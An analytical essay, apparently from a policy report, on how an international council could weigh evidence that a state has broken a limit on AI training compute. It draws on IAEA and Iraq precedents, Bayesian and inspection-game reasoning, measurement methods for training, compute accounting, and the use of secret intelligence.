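Under the usual rule, the party that asserts a fact has to prove it. If one state accuses another of a secret training run and the evidence is inconclusive, the accuser loses. The alternative is to require the inspected state to make verification possible. Inconclusive evidence then counts against the inspected state, at least if that state caused the uncertainty.

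The IAEA's standard inspection agreement, INFCIRC/153, contains the best-known clause of the second kind. Paragraph 19 lets the Board of Governors report a state to the Security Council if the Agency is "not able to verify" that the state has refrained from diversion, which means using nuclear material for weapons. The Board does not have to show that any material went into a weapon. Carlson explains that the drafters chose this wording because they doubted that inspectors, who were unlikely to find a finished bomb, would ever be able to prove diversion. The Board needed to be able to act when suspicion remained after the Agency had done what it could.

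The paragraph also protects the accused state by requiring the Board to take into account how much assurance the inspections already provide and to give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. If the state ignores this opportunity, the Board has a further reason to act. The state cannot challenge the Board's finding before the arbitral tribunal that the agreement provides for most other disputes.

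It is less clear how much evidence the Board needs before it can use paragraph 19. Carlson argues that if material has gone to an unknown purpose, the evidence must make diversion more likely than not, and the Agency must seriously investigate any reasonable explanation. If a state has failed to declare material or activities, however, Carlson presumes that the omission may be part of a diversion, and the state has to show otherwise. If a state refuses to cooperate at all, the Board can find it in noncompliance without deciding whether diversion occurred. The burden of proof can therefore move back and forth within one case, as inspectors produce an unexplained fact, the state explains it and the inspectors check the explanation.

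Security Council resolution 1441 put a much heavier burden on Iraq. All 15 members voted for it on 8 November 2002. The resolution, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441* (2002), gave Iraq 30 days to submit a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration" of its weapons programmes and required it to give inspectors immediate access to any site, record or official. False statements or omissions in the declaration, together with any failure to cooperate fully, would be a further material breach.

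The words "burden of proof" do not appear in resolution 1441, but the inspectors placed the burden on Iraq. They would assume that it had banned weapons unless it proved otherwise, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Bears Burden of Proof*. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspection commission, UNMOVIC, told PBS that "the burden of proof is on them". On 19 December, Blix reported that UNMOVIC could neither confirm nor disprove Iraq's statement that it had no such weapons (*U.N. Unable to Confirm or Disprove Iraq's Weapons Declaration*, 2002). A criminal court would acquit on such evidence, but under the resolution Iraq remained under suspicion.

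### Can a state prove a negative?

The obvious objection is that nobody can prove that something does not exist. After the war, Blix asked how anyone could prove that there was no tennis ball in a room, or no anthrax in all of Iraq (IAEA Bulletin, 2004).

A state can still do a lot to make its denial believable. In *Notes for Briefing the Security Council*, Blix (2003) listed evidence it could offer, such as budgets, letters of credit, production and destruction records, transport notes and interviews with people who did not fear reprisals. Blix (2002) told trainee inspectors in *Introductory lecture* that South Africa convinced other countries it had dismantled its nuclear weapons by opening up fully to inspectors and giving them complete evidence.

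Iraq could not have followed this example even if it had wanted to, because in 1991 it had destroyed many weapons without international inspectors present and, it said, in many cases without keeping records. By January 2003 UNMOVIC had carried out 150 inspections at 127 sites and found no "smoking gun", but it could not close a file merely because Iraq was unable to prove a negative. Blix later wrote for the Carnegie Endowment that in March UNMOVIC still could not rule out the existence of unaccounted-for weapons. He concluded that there were none only at the end of May, after the occupying powers had questioned large numbers of scientists and officials and offered rewards for tips.

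The objection holds for Iraq, but not for every rule that puts a burden on the inspected state. Iraq had to produce records that it might never have made. A treaty can instead specify from the first day which records a party must keep, so a party that keeps them can always meet its burden. Iraq had also used chemical weapons and deceived inspectors, and Blix relied on that history to justify asking so much of it. Most parties to a new AI agreement would have no such history.

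The objection is strongest against inferring from Iraq's failure to account for weapons that it still had them. A state with missing records may have breached a duty to keep them, and a council can find that breach with confidence. Missing records are much weaker evidence of a hidden arsenal, and Iraq did not have one.

### What an alarm is worth

How far a missing record or an alarm should change a council's mind is partly a matter of arithmetic. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, needs three numbers. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance, before any alarm, that a given state is exceeding a cap on training. A monitoring system raises an alarm in 90 per cent of real breaches, and in 5 per cent of cases where nothing is wrong. If the alarm sounds, the probability of a breach is

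(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 49%

Suppose a council uses a detection system in 2,000 reviews of whether a state is complying with an AI agreement. In 100 of them the state is cheating, and the system detects 90. In the other 1,900 the state is complying, but the system still raises 95 false alarms. Only 90 of the 185 alarms, or about 49 per cent, are therefore real, although many people expect a figure nearer 90 per cent.

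A second system with the same error rates, whose mistakes are independent of the first system's, would also flag 81 of the 90 real cases but only about five of the 95 false ones. When both systems flag a case, the probability of a breach rises to about 94 per cent.

This works only if the two systems fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose that one measures a building's heat and the other its electricity use, and that most false alarms come from cryptocurrency mines, which produce a lot of heat and use a lot of electricity. If the second system repeats 80 per cent of the first one's false alarms, 81 real cases remain alongside 76 false ones. The probability that a remaining case is real is then only about 52 per cent, so the second alarm adds almost no information. The same problem arises when two intelligence agencies rely on the same defector, and a council that sees only their conclusions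 may not notice. The error rates here are only illustrations, and how accurate such measurements of AI training can be is a separate technical question.

Finding nothing is also evidence of compliance, and it is stronger when inspectors were more likely to detect a breach. If the first system raises no alarm, the probability of a breach falls from 5 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. If the system could detect only one breach in five, the probability would fall only to 4.2 per cent. Blix made much the same point to the Security Council in January 2003, when Iraqi officials were presenting clean inspections as proof of innocence. Inspectors had found nothing at the sites they visited, but Iraq was a large country with other places to hide things.

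The hardest number to agree on is the starting probability of a breach. An ally might start at 1 per cent and a rival at 30 per cent. If both reason correctly, one alarm moves them to 15 and 89 per cent, and a second, independent alarm moves them to 77 and 99 per cent. More evidence can bring hostile governments closer together, but it has to be good evidence that both accept. A secretariat could avoid choosing a starting probability by reporting how much likelier the observations would be if there had been a breach than if there had not (18 times likelier for one alarm in this example) and leaving governments to defend their own assumptions.

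### Where to set the threshold

What a council should do depends on both the probability of a breach and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let p be the probability of a breach, L_false the loss from finding a breach that never happened, and L_missed the loss from failing to find a real one. This simple version assumes that correct decisions cause no loss.

If the council finds a breach, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × L_false. If it makes no finding, its expected loss is p × L_missed. A finding is the better choice when

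(1 − p) × L_false < p × L_missed

or, after rearranging, when

p > L_false / (L_false + L_missed)

If a missed breach is three times as bad as a false finding, the threshold for a finding is 1/(1 + 3), or 25 per cent. If a false finding is three times as bad as a missed breach, the threshold is 75 per cent. A single alarm, which puts the probability of a breach at 49 per cent, would justify a finding only in the first case. Two independent alarms would justify a finding in both cases.

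Every standard of proof implies a judgement about the relative harm of a false finding and a missed breach. The balance of probabilities treats them as equally bad, while a requirement of 95 per cent certainty treats a false finding as 19 times worse. Someone who believes that one secret training run could lead to catastrophe will want a low threshold, and someone who expects a false accusation to wreck the agreement will want a high one, so the two can vote differently even when they agree completely about the evidence.

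### How the threshold affects cheating

Governments decide whether to cheat partly on the basis of how they expect the council to judge them, so the chance of a breach is not fixed at 5 per cent, as assumed so far. Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, at first for nuclear test bans. Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir survey the work in *Inspection Games* (2002).

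Suppose a party gains 300 units if it cheats and escapes a finding, and loses 100 if the council finds it in breach, rightly or wrongly. With the same monitoring systems as before, the average results are as follows.

| Evidence available | Threshold | If the party complies | If the party cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 25% | −5 | −60 |
| One system | 75% | 0 | +300 |
| Two independent systems | 75% | −0.25 | −24 |

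With one system, no alarm can reach a threshold of 75 per cent, so innocent states are never subject to a false finding, but cheating is never punished either. A threshold of 25 per cent deters cheating, but a complying state then faces a 5 per cent risk of a false finding at every review, and after enough reviews it may prefer to leave the agreement. If the threshold were so low that every review ended in a finding, a party would lose 100 whether or not it cheated, and would have no reason to comply. The second monitoring system works better than any adjustment of the threshold, because it deters cheating while almost eliminating false findings.

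Success in deterring cheating can make the threshold less effective. Suppose the 25 per cent threshold works so well that hardly anyone cheats, and council members lower their starting probability of cheating from 5 to 1 per cent. One alarm now raises that probability to only 15 per cent, which is below the threshold. If they judge each case afresh, they will decline to make a finding. Other states can work this out too, so cheating becomes safe again. In the basic inspection game, neither constant compliance nor constant cheating is stable, and the inspected party cheats some of the time.

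Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir show that the inspector can escape this cycle by announcing a rule in advance and committing to it. The inspected party then does best to comply. This is a reason to write the standard, and the kinds of evidence that meet it, into a treaty before anyone is under suspicion. But if the rule deters everyone, then every alarm is false, and the council must still act on alarms or the deterrent disappears. Few governments would vote to condemn a state they believed was innocent.

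### Different standards for different steps

That discomfort is smaller if an alarm leads to an inspection instead of a condemnation. The decision rule supports the same approach, since a low probability of a violation can justify a request for an explanation, which does little harm if it proves needless. A finding that leads to penalties needs a high probability because it may do great harm if it is false. A treaty could require reasonable suspicion for a request, reasonable grounds for an inspection, a balance of probabilities for a finding that the state must correct something, and conclusive evidence for anything that might lead to serious penalties.

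Waiting for more evidence can greatly reduce the expected loss. Suppose a council has had one alarm, which puts the probability of a violation at 49 per cent, and it counts a wrongful finding and a missed violation each as a loss of 100. If it decides now, making no finding is slightly better, with an expected loss of about 49. If it first orders an independent inspection with the same error rates as the alarm, and follows the result, its expected loss falls to about 7. The inspection is worth ordering unless it would cause a loss of more than about 41 on the same scale, perhaps because the host would lose valuable secrets or because a dangerous training run would finish in the meantime.

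Nuclear inspectors already work roughly like this. Carlson distinguishes discrepancies, which the inspectors and the state can readily resolve, from anomalies, which might indicate diversion and can lead to a finding if they persist. The Board has also treated breaches as serious without finding noncompliance. It did so with South Korea in 2004 and Egypt soon afterwards, after both had failed to declare nuclear material or activities. The American reports on New START similarly had a separate category of "concern".

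Governments can misuse intermediate labels. One that wants to act can present an open question as a verdict. Blix complained that the Bush administration "took away the question marks" in the inspectors' reports and put in exclamation points, according to the IAEA Bulletin. Other governments can avoid acting by leaving a case at "concern" for years. A treaty could make both harder by defining what each label means and setting a date on which the council must either move the case up a step or close it.

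## What can evidence about AI training show?

The alarm rates in the council's calculations were illustrative. Since 2025, researchers have begun to measure real alarm rates, though mostly on a few chips at a time or in simulations. Their work also shows which innocent explanations a council would have to rule out before treating an observation as proof of a forbidden training run.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides a verifier's work into checking that a party's declarations about its computing are true and checking that they leave nothing out. Most kinds of evidence help with only one of these.

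### Chips, buildings and electricity

Sales and production records show how much computing a party could do. These records are unusually good for AI chips because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the advanced processors and only three firms make the memory they use. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. It could attribute another 1.1 million only to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Further work could probably reduce the number unaccounted for to about a million, still enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000. But a missing chip may be broken, in a warehouse, or with a dealer who keeps poor records, and even when the owner is known, these records don't show what the owner computed.

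Satellites can find large data centres. Ten thousand H100s give off about 10 megawatts of heat and need cooling towers that are unusual for such a small building. In one test, a program that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Smaller clusters are harder to identify because a thousand chips need cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel, and a hundred fit in a shipping container.

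Large, steady electricity bills are weaker evidence of AI training, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have them too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that even at a known computing centre, total power use cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling.

A faster meter can do better, because during a large training run the chips pause their calculations about once a second to exchange results, and the whole building's power use dips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a data centre that was supposed to be doing only inference (using a finished model to answer requests). With at least two meter readings a second, its method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs within five minutes, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

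Over the 288 five-minute periods in a day, an inspector who reacted to every alarm would wrongly suspect an innocent data centre about three times. Combining each day's readings cut this to three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

The meter detects the rhythm regardless of its cause. Running a model through a large batch of test questions can produce a rhythm similar to that of training, as can a group of servers dedicated to reading customers' prompts. The error rates also depend on how closely real data centres resemble the simulated ones, and companies do not share the measurements that would show this.

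### What the chips were doing

Power measurements taken at a chip can show whether it is being used for AI training. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI computing with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models absent from its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's parameters.

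Nvidia's chips also report their own temperature, memory use and power draw. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine such readings from 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. They identified training with 98.2 per cent accuracy and mistook about 3 per cent of other work for training. At that rate, an inspector checking 10,000 chips that were all serving customers would wrongly flag about 300 as training.

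The operator controls the software that collects these readings, so they are good evidence only if the hardware protects them from alteration. When the researchers disguised the training, accuracy fell to 43 per cent in the hardest case. A clean result is therefore weak evidence of compliance when a party has a strong motive to hide something.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tried the opposite approach, fitting a monitor only to an operator's declared work so that anything else would raise an alarm. On one H200 running a small model, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training mixed in with permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that rate held, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, and inspectors would have to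 combine the signals somehow before acting on them.

Inspectors can cause false alarms or missed detections by leaving gaps in a monitor's reference recordings. When Kimpson left an idle chip out of the recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle. A different gap made the monitor miss all 188 episodes without raising any false alarms, and only a trial with known training revealed the fault. A council should ask for such a trial before it accepts the absence of alarms as evidence of compliance.

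Chips that train one model together exchange data constantly, so the traffic between them is another source of evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a cluster's traffic as raw evidence, which a verifier would compare with the declared work. Heavy traffic alone proves little, because companies also spread large models over many chips to serve customers, and they move backups and datasets. Recordings of encrypted traffic are useful only if the operator shares the key, and a recorder in a declared data centre provides no evidence about undeclared ones.

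The operator's own logs are potentially the most detailed evidence, since they can list every job, the chips it used and how long it ran. A digital signature can show that a log has not changed since it was signed, but not that it was accurate. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that produces signed records of this kind for small models that work with images and tables. Chips could in principle sign the records themselves, so that a verifier would not have to trust the operator. But outsiders have often broken chips' security features, and in 2024 Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in such features across its own and AMD's products. A gap in a log may also have an ordinary cause, such as a crash or a change of software.

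### Repeating the work, testing the model and asking the staff

Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. Because short stretches of training are almost exactly repeatable, a verifier can take one copy, repeat the next few steps with the declared data, and check whether the result matches what the developer recorded. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that this does not work for a whole run from scratch, because two honest runs that start from different random numbers end in different but equally valid models.

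Training computations are almost, but not exactly, repeatable because computers round numbers. Adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and different chips add in different orders. In an example from *Hawkeye* (2026), the same calculation came to 0 on one Nvidia chip and 0.0020 on another. A verifier who expects a perfect match would therefore accuse honest developers, while one who allows some difference has to decide how much.

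Alternatively, the developer can fix the order of every operation from the start. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) did this for a model with 1.6 billion parameters, and anyone can now repeat any of the model's training steps on ordinary hardware and get the same answer to the last digit. Fixing the order made the computation somewhat slower. Outsiders can repeat the steps because the developers published the model and all its data, which few companies would do.

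A verifier does not need to repeat every step. If 1 per cent of the recorded segments are false, the chance that 300 randomly chosen segments include at least one false one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If all 300 match, the declared training probably happened as described. The chips may still have done other work that nobody declared.

Tests of a finished model show what it can do, so they settle whether it complies with an agreement that limits certain abilities. They are poor evidence of how much computation its training took. Training methods improve, so a new model can match an older one that took far more computation to train. A developer can also get better answers by letting a model compute for longer when someone uses it. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that no existing legal threshold attaches a duty to this computation during use. A surprisingly capable model is therefore a reason to investigate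 whether its developer exceeded a limit on training compute, but it is hardly proof of a breach.

Staff can testify to things that meters don't record, such as who ordered a run and whether the government knew. Large projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests sending many employees to regular private meetings with inspectors, so that attending one does not identify anyone as an informer.

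Nobody has measured how often this kind of testimony is wrong. An engineer who sees only part of a project may mistake a permitted experiment for the start of a forbidden run, and some witnesses have grudges. Cash rewards may encourage people to make up stories, so the same paper proposes paying only when independent evidence confirms the story. Testimony will also become scarcer as AI takes over more of the engineering and fewer people know what a cluster is doing.

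### Which operations count?

Two governments could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether a developer had exceeded a cap, because training involves more than one activity. The 6 in the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D covers two steps. Running one token through a model takes about 2N operations, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes another 4N. Inference needs only the first step.

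Reinforcement learning mixes training and inference. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer then trains the model on some of them. Generating the attempts is inference, physically the same work as answering customers' requests, and it can take most of the computation. A probe could therefore correctly classify most of a cluster's work as inference while the developer was using the whole cluster to train a model.

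Suppose that a company develops a model with 100 billion parameters under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, and that its accounts are as follows.

| Activity | Operations (× 10²⁴) |
|---|---|
| First training, on 10 trillion tokens | 6.0 |
| Having a model twice the size write 2 trillion of those tokens | 0.8 |
| Generating 20 trillion tokens of attempts for reinforcement learning | 4.0 |
| Training on 2 trillion tokens of the attempts | 1.2 |
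| Small experiments and abandoned runs | 2.0 |

The company has complied if the total includes only the two rows that adjust the final model's parameters (7.2 × 10²⁴), but not if it includes everything except the experiments (12 × 10²⁴).

The EU's AI Act leans towards the second answer. It counts computation for activities meant to improve a model before release, explicitly including synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). By contrast, the US executive order that required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ operations did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

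Distillation is the training of one model on the output of another. The table counts the compute used to generate that output, but not the compute used to train the model that generated it. If a treaty counted both, a small firm could exceed the cap by training on the output of a large company's model. But leaving out the original model's training compute would omit the source of much of the new model's ability. The dispute over the Chinese company DeepSeek's compute is partly about whether to count compute of this kind.

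One solution is to set a separate limit for later training. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the draft treaty on superintelligence caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training (further training of an already trained model) at 10²³ FLOP. Anyone who modifies an existing model then has to count only the compute they add, and doesn't need to know how much the original developer used.

Ten thousand chips that are busy for a month use the same chip-hours and electricity whether they run one large job or a hundred small experiments, so inspectors cannot tell the two apart from those totals. Fluctuations in power use can help. In a single run, all the chips pause together, so their power use drops at the same time. The swings of independent jobs partly cancel, so for a hundred equal jobs the combined swing should be only about a tenth as large as for a single run.

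Companies may also split one training run between several sites, for example because no single site has enough electricity. If three data centres each contribute 4 × 10²⁴ operations, the run exceeds the cap although no single site does, and the traffic between them could be mistaken for routine data copying. A treaty can deal with this by counting operations per model rather than per building or company. Each large model would have an identifier, under which every site that worked on it would report its share of the operations. Definitions like these leave the accused party fewer ways to accept the measurements but deny the breach, although they do not make the measurements more accurate.

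### The same chips on both sides of a limit

Suppose the treaty is perfectly clear, and inspectors know for certain that 10,000 H100 chips worked on a single model for 29 days without interruption. At its peak, an H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second. The most that the cluster could have done is

10,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × (29 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Utilisation is the fraction of this peak that the chips achieve in practice. They lose the rest while waiting for data and for each other. At 25 per cent utilisation the cluster would have performed about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and at 50 per cent about 1.2 × 10²⁵. The run breached a cap of 10²⁵ if utilisation was above about 40 per cent, which is ordinary for training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives a utilisation range of under 1 per cent to about 90 per cent across all kinds of AI work.

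Inspectors can also work backwards from the declared amount of computation to the chip time it should have required. If a developer declares 6.2 × 10²⁴ operations and inspectors assume a high efficiency of 50 per cent, training should have taken about 3.5 million chip-hours. If the cluster was busy for 7 million, half of its time looks unexplained, although the developer may just have written slow software. The paper suggests assuming a realistic level of efficiency instead of the best possible one, and even offering technical help to developers who fall short, to avoid accusing them wrongly.

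Repeated calculations cause another discrepancy. To save memory, developers often throw away intermediate results and recompute them later, which can raise the work from 6N to 8N operations per token. If the 50 per cent figure includes such repeats, only three-quarters of the 12.4 × 10²⁴ operations, or 9.3 × 10²⁴, are unique, and the run is back under the cap. A treaty has to specify whether repeats count, and it should also specify how to count 8-bit operations, which an H100 performs about twice as fast as the 16-bit operations assumed here.

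It is better to calculate total training compute from the number of parameters and tokens than to infer it from the hardware. The developer knows both numbers exactly, and a verifier can test the declared figures by repeating samples of the training. The verifier then needs the chip-hours only to check that the hardware had no spare capacity for a second, undeclared run.

### How nuclear inspectors handle missing material

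IAEA inspectors face a similar problem at plants that process nuclear material as powder or liquid. At each stocktaking they calculate the material unaccounted for:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If measurements were perfect and no material were lost, the difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material would be zero, but in practice it hardly ever is. In 1994, a plutonium fuel plant at Tokai, Japan, had about 70 kg less plutonium in its measured inventory than in its records, largely because powder had stuck to the equipment.

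The IAEA therefore works out in advance how large an error to expect and treats a discrepancy as significant only if it is too large for that error to explain. For plutonium, the amount of concern is 8 kg, roughly what a first bomb might require. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) gives the IAEA's target as about a 90 per cent chance of detecting a significant diversion. A common choice of false-alarm rate for this target is 5 per cent.

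These two percentages determine how accurate the measurements must be. Let σ be the standard deviation of the measurement error, and suppose that errors follow a normal distribution. Setting the alarm at 1.64σ gives 5 per cent false alarms, and a loss must exceed that level by another 1.28σ for a 90 per cent chance of detection. The smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect is then

1.64σ + 1.28σ ≈ 2.9σ

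To detect a loss of 8 kg, the measurement error (σ) must be no more than about 2.7 kg. If the error is 1 per cent of the plutonium handled, the plant can process only about 270 kg between stocktakings. A plant that processes 8,000 kg a year far exceeds this limit, so inspectors there also need frequent stocktakings, cameras and seals.

If inspectors can estimate the utilisation of the 10,000 H100s with a standard error of 5 percentage points (an illustrative figure), σ is about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. By the same test, the smallest amount of undeclared work they can reliably detect is then about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, more than a third of the cap. For 100,000 chips that all share the same estimation error, it would be 3.6 × 10²⁵, several times the cap. Measurements this imprecise might suit an agreement meant to detect only very large violations.

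Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines what each of the IAEA's tools offers for AI. Stocktaking suits chips better than computation. Inspectors can recount chips or plutonium if a count is in doubt, but a finished calculation leaves only records and saved models. The IAEA's practice of stating its expected error in advance would be easy to apply to AI, but no AI agreement has yet set such figures.

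### Proving compliance without handing over the model

A model's weights (its parameters) are among a company's most valuable secrets, because anyone who copies them can run the model. Its training code is nearly as sensitive. An innocent party may therefore refuse to show a verifier the evidence that would clear it. Researchers are looking for ways to prove narrow facts about a model while hiding the rest.

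The simplest tool is a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing the file changes the code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. If a developer hands over hashes of its data and saved models during training, it cannot substitute different files later without the change being detectable. Someone still has to examine a sample of the files, because the hashes do not show that they are what the developer claims.

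Evidence about AI training could be checked on a small computing cluster that both sides guard. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a design in which the verifier supplies and secures the machines, so it can trust the results. The host watches the people who use the machines and controls what information leaves. At the strictest setting, the only output is a yes or a no. The paper listed building such clusters as an open problem in 2025.

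Checking inference this way is close to practical. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports exact predictions of language models' outputs on four types of Nvidia chip, if the verifier knows a few key settings. *DiFR* (2025) covers cases where operators use varied hardware and software and small numerical differences remain. An operator who says that a cluster spent the month serving customers could support the claim by letting a verifier regenerate a sample of the answers.

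Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for the shared cluster. These are mathematical methods for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) sorts existing systems by what they prove: that a particular model produced an output, that every step of a training run was carried out correctly, or that the training had a certain property.

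Proving every training step would be the ideal way to check compliance with a compute cap, but it is much too slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a modest image-recognition model, so 100,000 steps would take nearly three years. The paper's own method instead proves how well the finished model scores on a test. The developer commits to a model before the auditor chooses the test questions. Proving the main calculations for a model with 13 billion parameters took 131 seconds, and an auditor could check the proof in less than half a second. Such a proof could establish that a secret model had passed a required safety test, but it could not help settle a dispute over how many operations the training took.

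Some rules seem to require disclosure regardless of what the mathematics allows. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes enforcing limits on research methods by having developers submit all code for training on monitored clusters, so that inspectors can check it for forbidden techniques.

Researchers agree more on the promise of these tools than on how soon they will be ready. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing state or company secrets. An earlier Oxford study, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), deliberately made pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, according to a summary by the research institute IAPS. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concluded that many of the ideal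 technical solutions were not yet feasible, but that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, could often replace them.

That still looks right at the end of 2026, since the technical methods have been tried only in simulations or on a small scale. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology. A government that had to show it was complying this year would mostly have to do so by letting inspectors in.

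## Can secret intelligence support a finding?

Inspectors can enter only the buildings they know about, and a government hiding a data centre will not declare it. The first hint may come from a foreign intelligence agency, through an intercepted phone call, a satellite better than any sold commercially, or an informer among the engineers. *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) argues that such agencies are better than inspectors at finding early signs of secret activity, while inspectors have the legitimacy to visit a site and confirm or disprove the suspicion. But an agency that shares secret intelligence may lose its source, and the accused state may have to respond to evidence it is not allowed to see.

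### The disclosure dilemma

In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan was misleading it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help other countries to act, but kept the information secret. *Secrets in Global Governance*, by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, calls this a disclosure dilemma: publishing a secret would put pressure on a violator but would also let it adapt, for example by changing its phones, moving equipment underground or arresting an informer. After the United States published photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, the director of the CIA wrote that the disclosures had damaged American intelligence collection.

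Publishing only the conclusion seldom persuades other governments, because they cannot check it and they know the accuser has an interest in the outcome. Sharing the raw intelligence only with close allies is safer than publishing it, but may not win a vote. On the IAEA's Board, for example, the United States might trust only a few members, such as Britain and Australia, with raw intelligence but also need the votes of countries like Ghana and Estonia.

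Carnegie and Carson propose using an international body that can keep secrets. A government briefs a few of the body's officials, the body's experts compare the material with what they already know, and the body publishes a conclusion without the sensitive details. This works only if other states believe the experts are competent and neutral. The secrecy need not be perfect. An official at one organisation told Carnegie and Carson that its members expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems, but the systems still kept most others out.

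They tested the idea on nuclear weapons, war crimes, trade and foreign investment, comparing the periods before and after a change in how well the relevant body protected secrets. Protection improved in the first three cases but weakened at the body that arbitrates investment disputes, after leaks and a crisis of legitimacy. For the nuclear case, Carnegie and Carson (2020), in *Nuclear Proliferation*, examined every known case of proliferation and used new data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA. They found that stronger protection led governments to share more intelligence, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

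The first result is easier to believe than the second. The IAEA's reforms followed the end of the Cold War and the discovery of Iraq's hidden nuclear programme in 1991, and both events gave governments other reasons to share intelligence or abandon weapons work. Even with statistical controls, a comparison over time cannot easily separate the effects of the reforms from the effects of these events.

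Better secrecy also gives more influence to the states with the best spies. They choose what to hand over, and they have little reason to incriminate themselves or their allies. A body that depends on them will therefore investigate their rivals more closely, even if every document it receives is genuine. Under an AI agreement, much of the secret evidence about China would probably come from the United States, and much of the secret evidence about the United States from China.

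Company secrets cause a similar problem. In a trade dispute over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to give the European Union details of its firms' costs, saying that competitors might benefit. Outsiders could not tell whether it was protecting its firms or concealing a violation. A council would face the same uncertainty if an AI company refused to show its training records.

### The documents on Iran

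In 2005 a member state told the IAEA about a collection of more than a thousand pages that seemed to come from an Iranian weapons project. Its letters, reports, videos and engineering drawings concerned a uranium compound called green salt, tests of high explosives, and a new payload for a missile. The IAEA called this material the "alleged studies".

Iran had little chance to examine the intelligence material that the IAEA held on it. Director General Mohamed ElBaradei told the IAEA Board that the Agency had much of the material only in electronic form and lacked permission to give Iran copies (*Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*, 2008). He said it would clearly help the investigation to release the documents that would not help anyone build a bomb. Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, complained that Iranian experts saw only 86 pages, as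 slides, and had to take notes, according to Iran Watch's *U.S. Ignores Outcome of IAEA Technical Examination of its Allegations* (2008). Soltanieh also said that all but one of the documents came from the United States, that the letters did not follow the defence ministry's format and that no page had a classification mark.

Iran's 117-page written reply confirmed some of the names of people, places and organisations but dismissed the documents as forgeries. According to Iran Watch's *Amano's New Report Repetition of Unfounded Claims*, Iran had also asked for an independent team to examine the documents and said that the United States always opposed this.

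Some outsiders shared Iran's doubts. Common Dreams' *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009) accused the Agency of making little effort to test the documents or question the governments that held them. A two-page document that arrived later, about a device for starting a nuclear chain reaction, had even less support. Global Issues' *History of Key Document in IAEA Probe Suggests Israeli Forgery* (2014) reports that Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector, said ElBaradei found that it lacked credibility because it had no chain of custody, identifiable source or official markings.

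Missing marks do little to show whether a document is authentic, because a forger may forget to add them and an intelligence agency may remove them to protect a source. Determining whether the documents were authentic would have required comparing the originals with other Iranian documents, and the Agency did not have the originals.

In November 2011, the IAEA reported how it had checked information supplied by a state (IAEA 2011). Its staff met with that state several times and questioned it about its forensic tests and its sources. More than ten member states provided other information, including financial and travel records. The Agency also collected satellite images and open publications, and interviewed people involved in the work. It judged the information "overall, credible" because these sources agreed on the technical content, people and dates.

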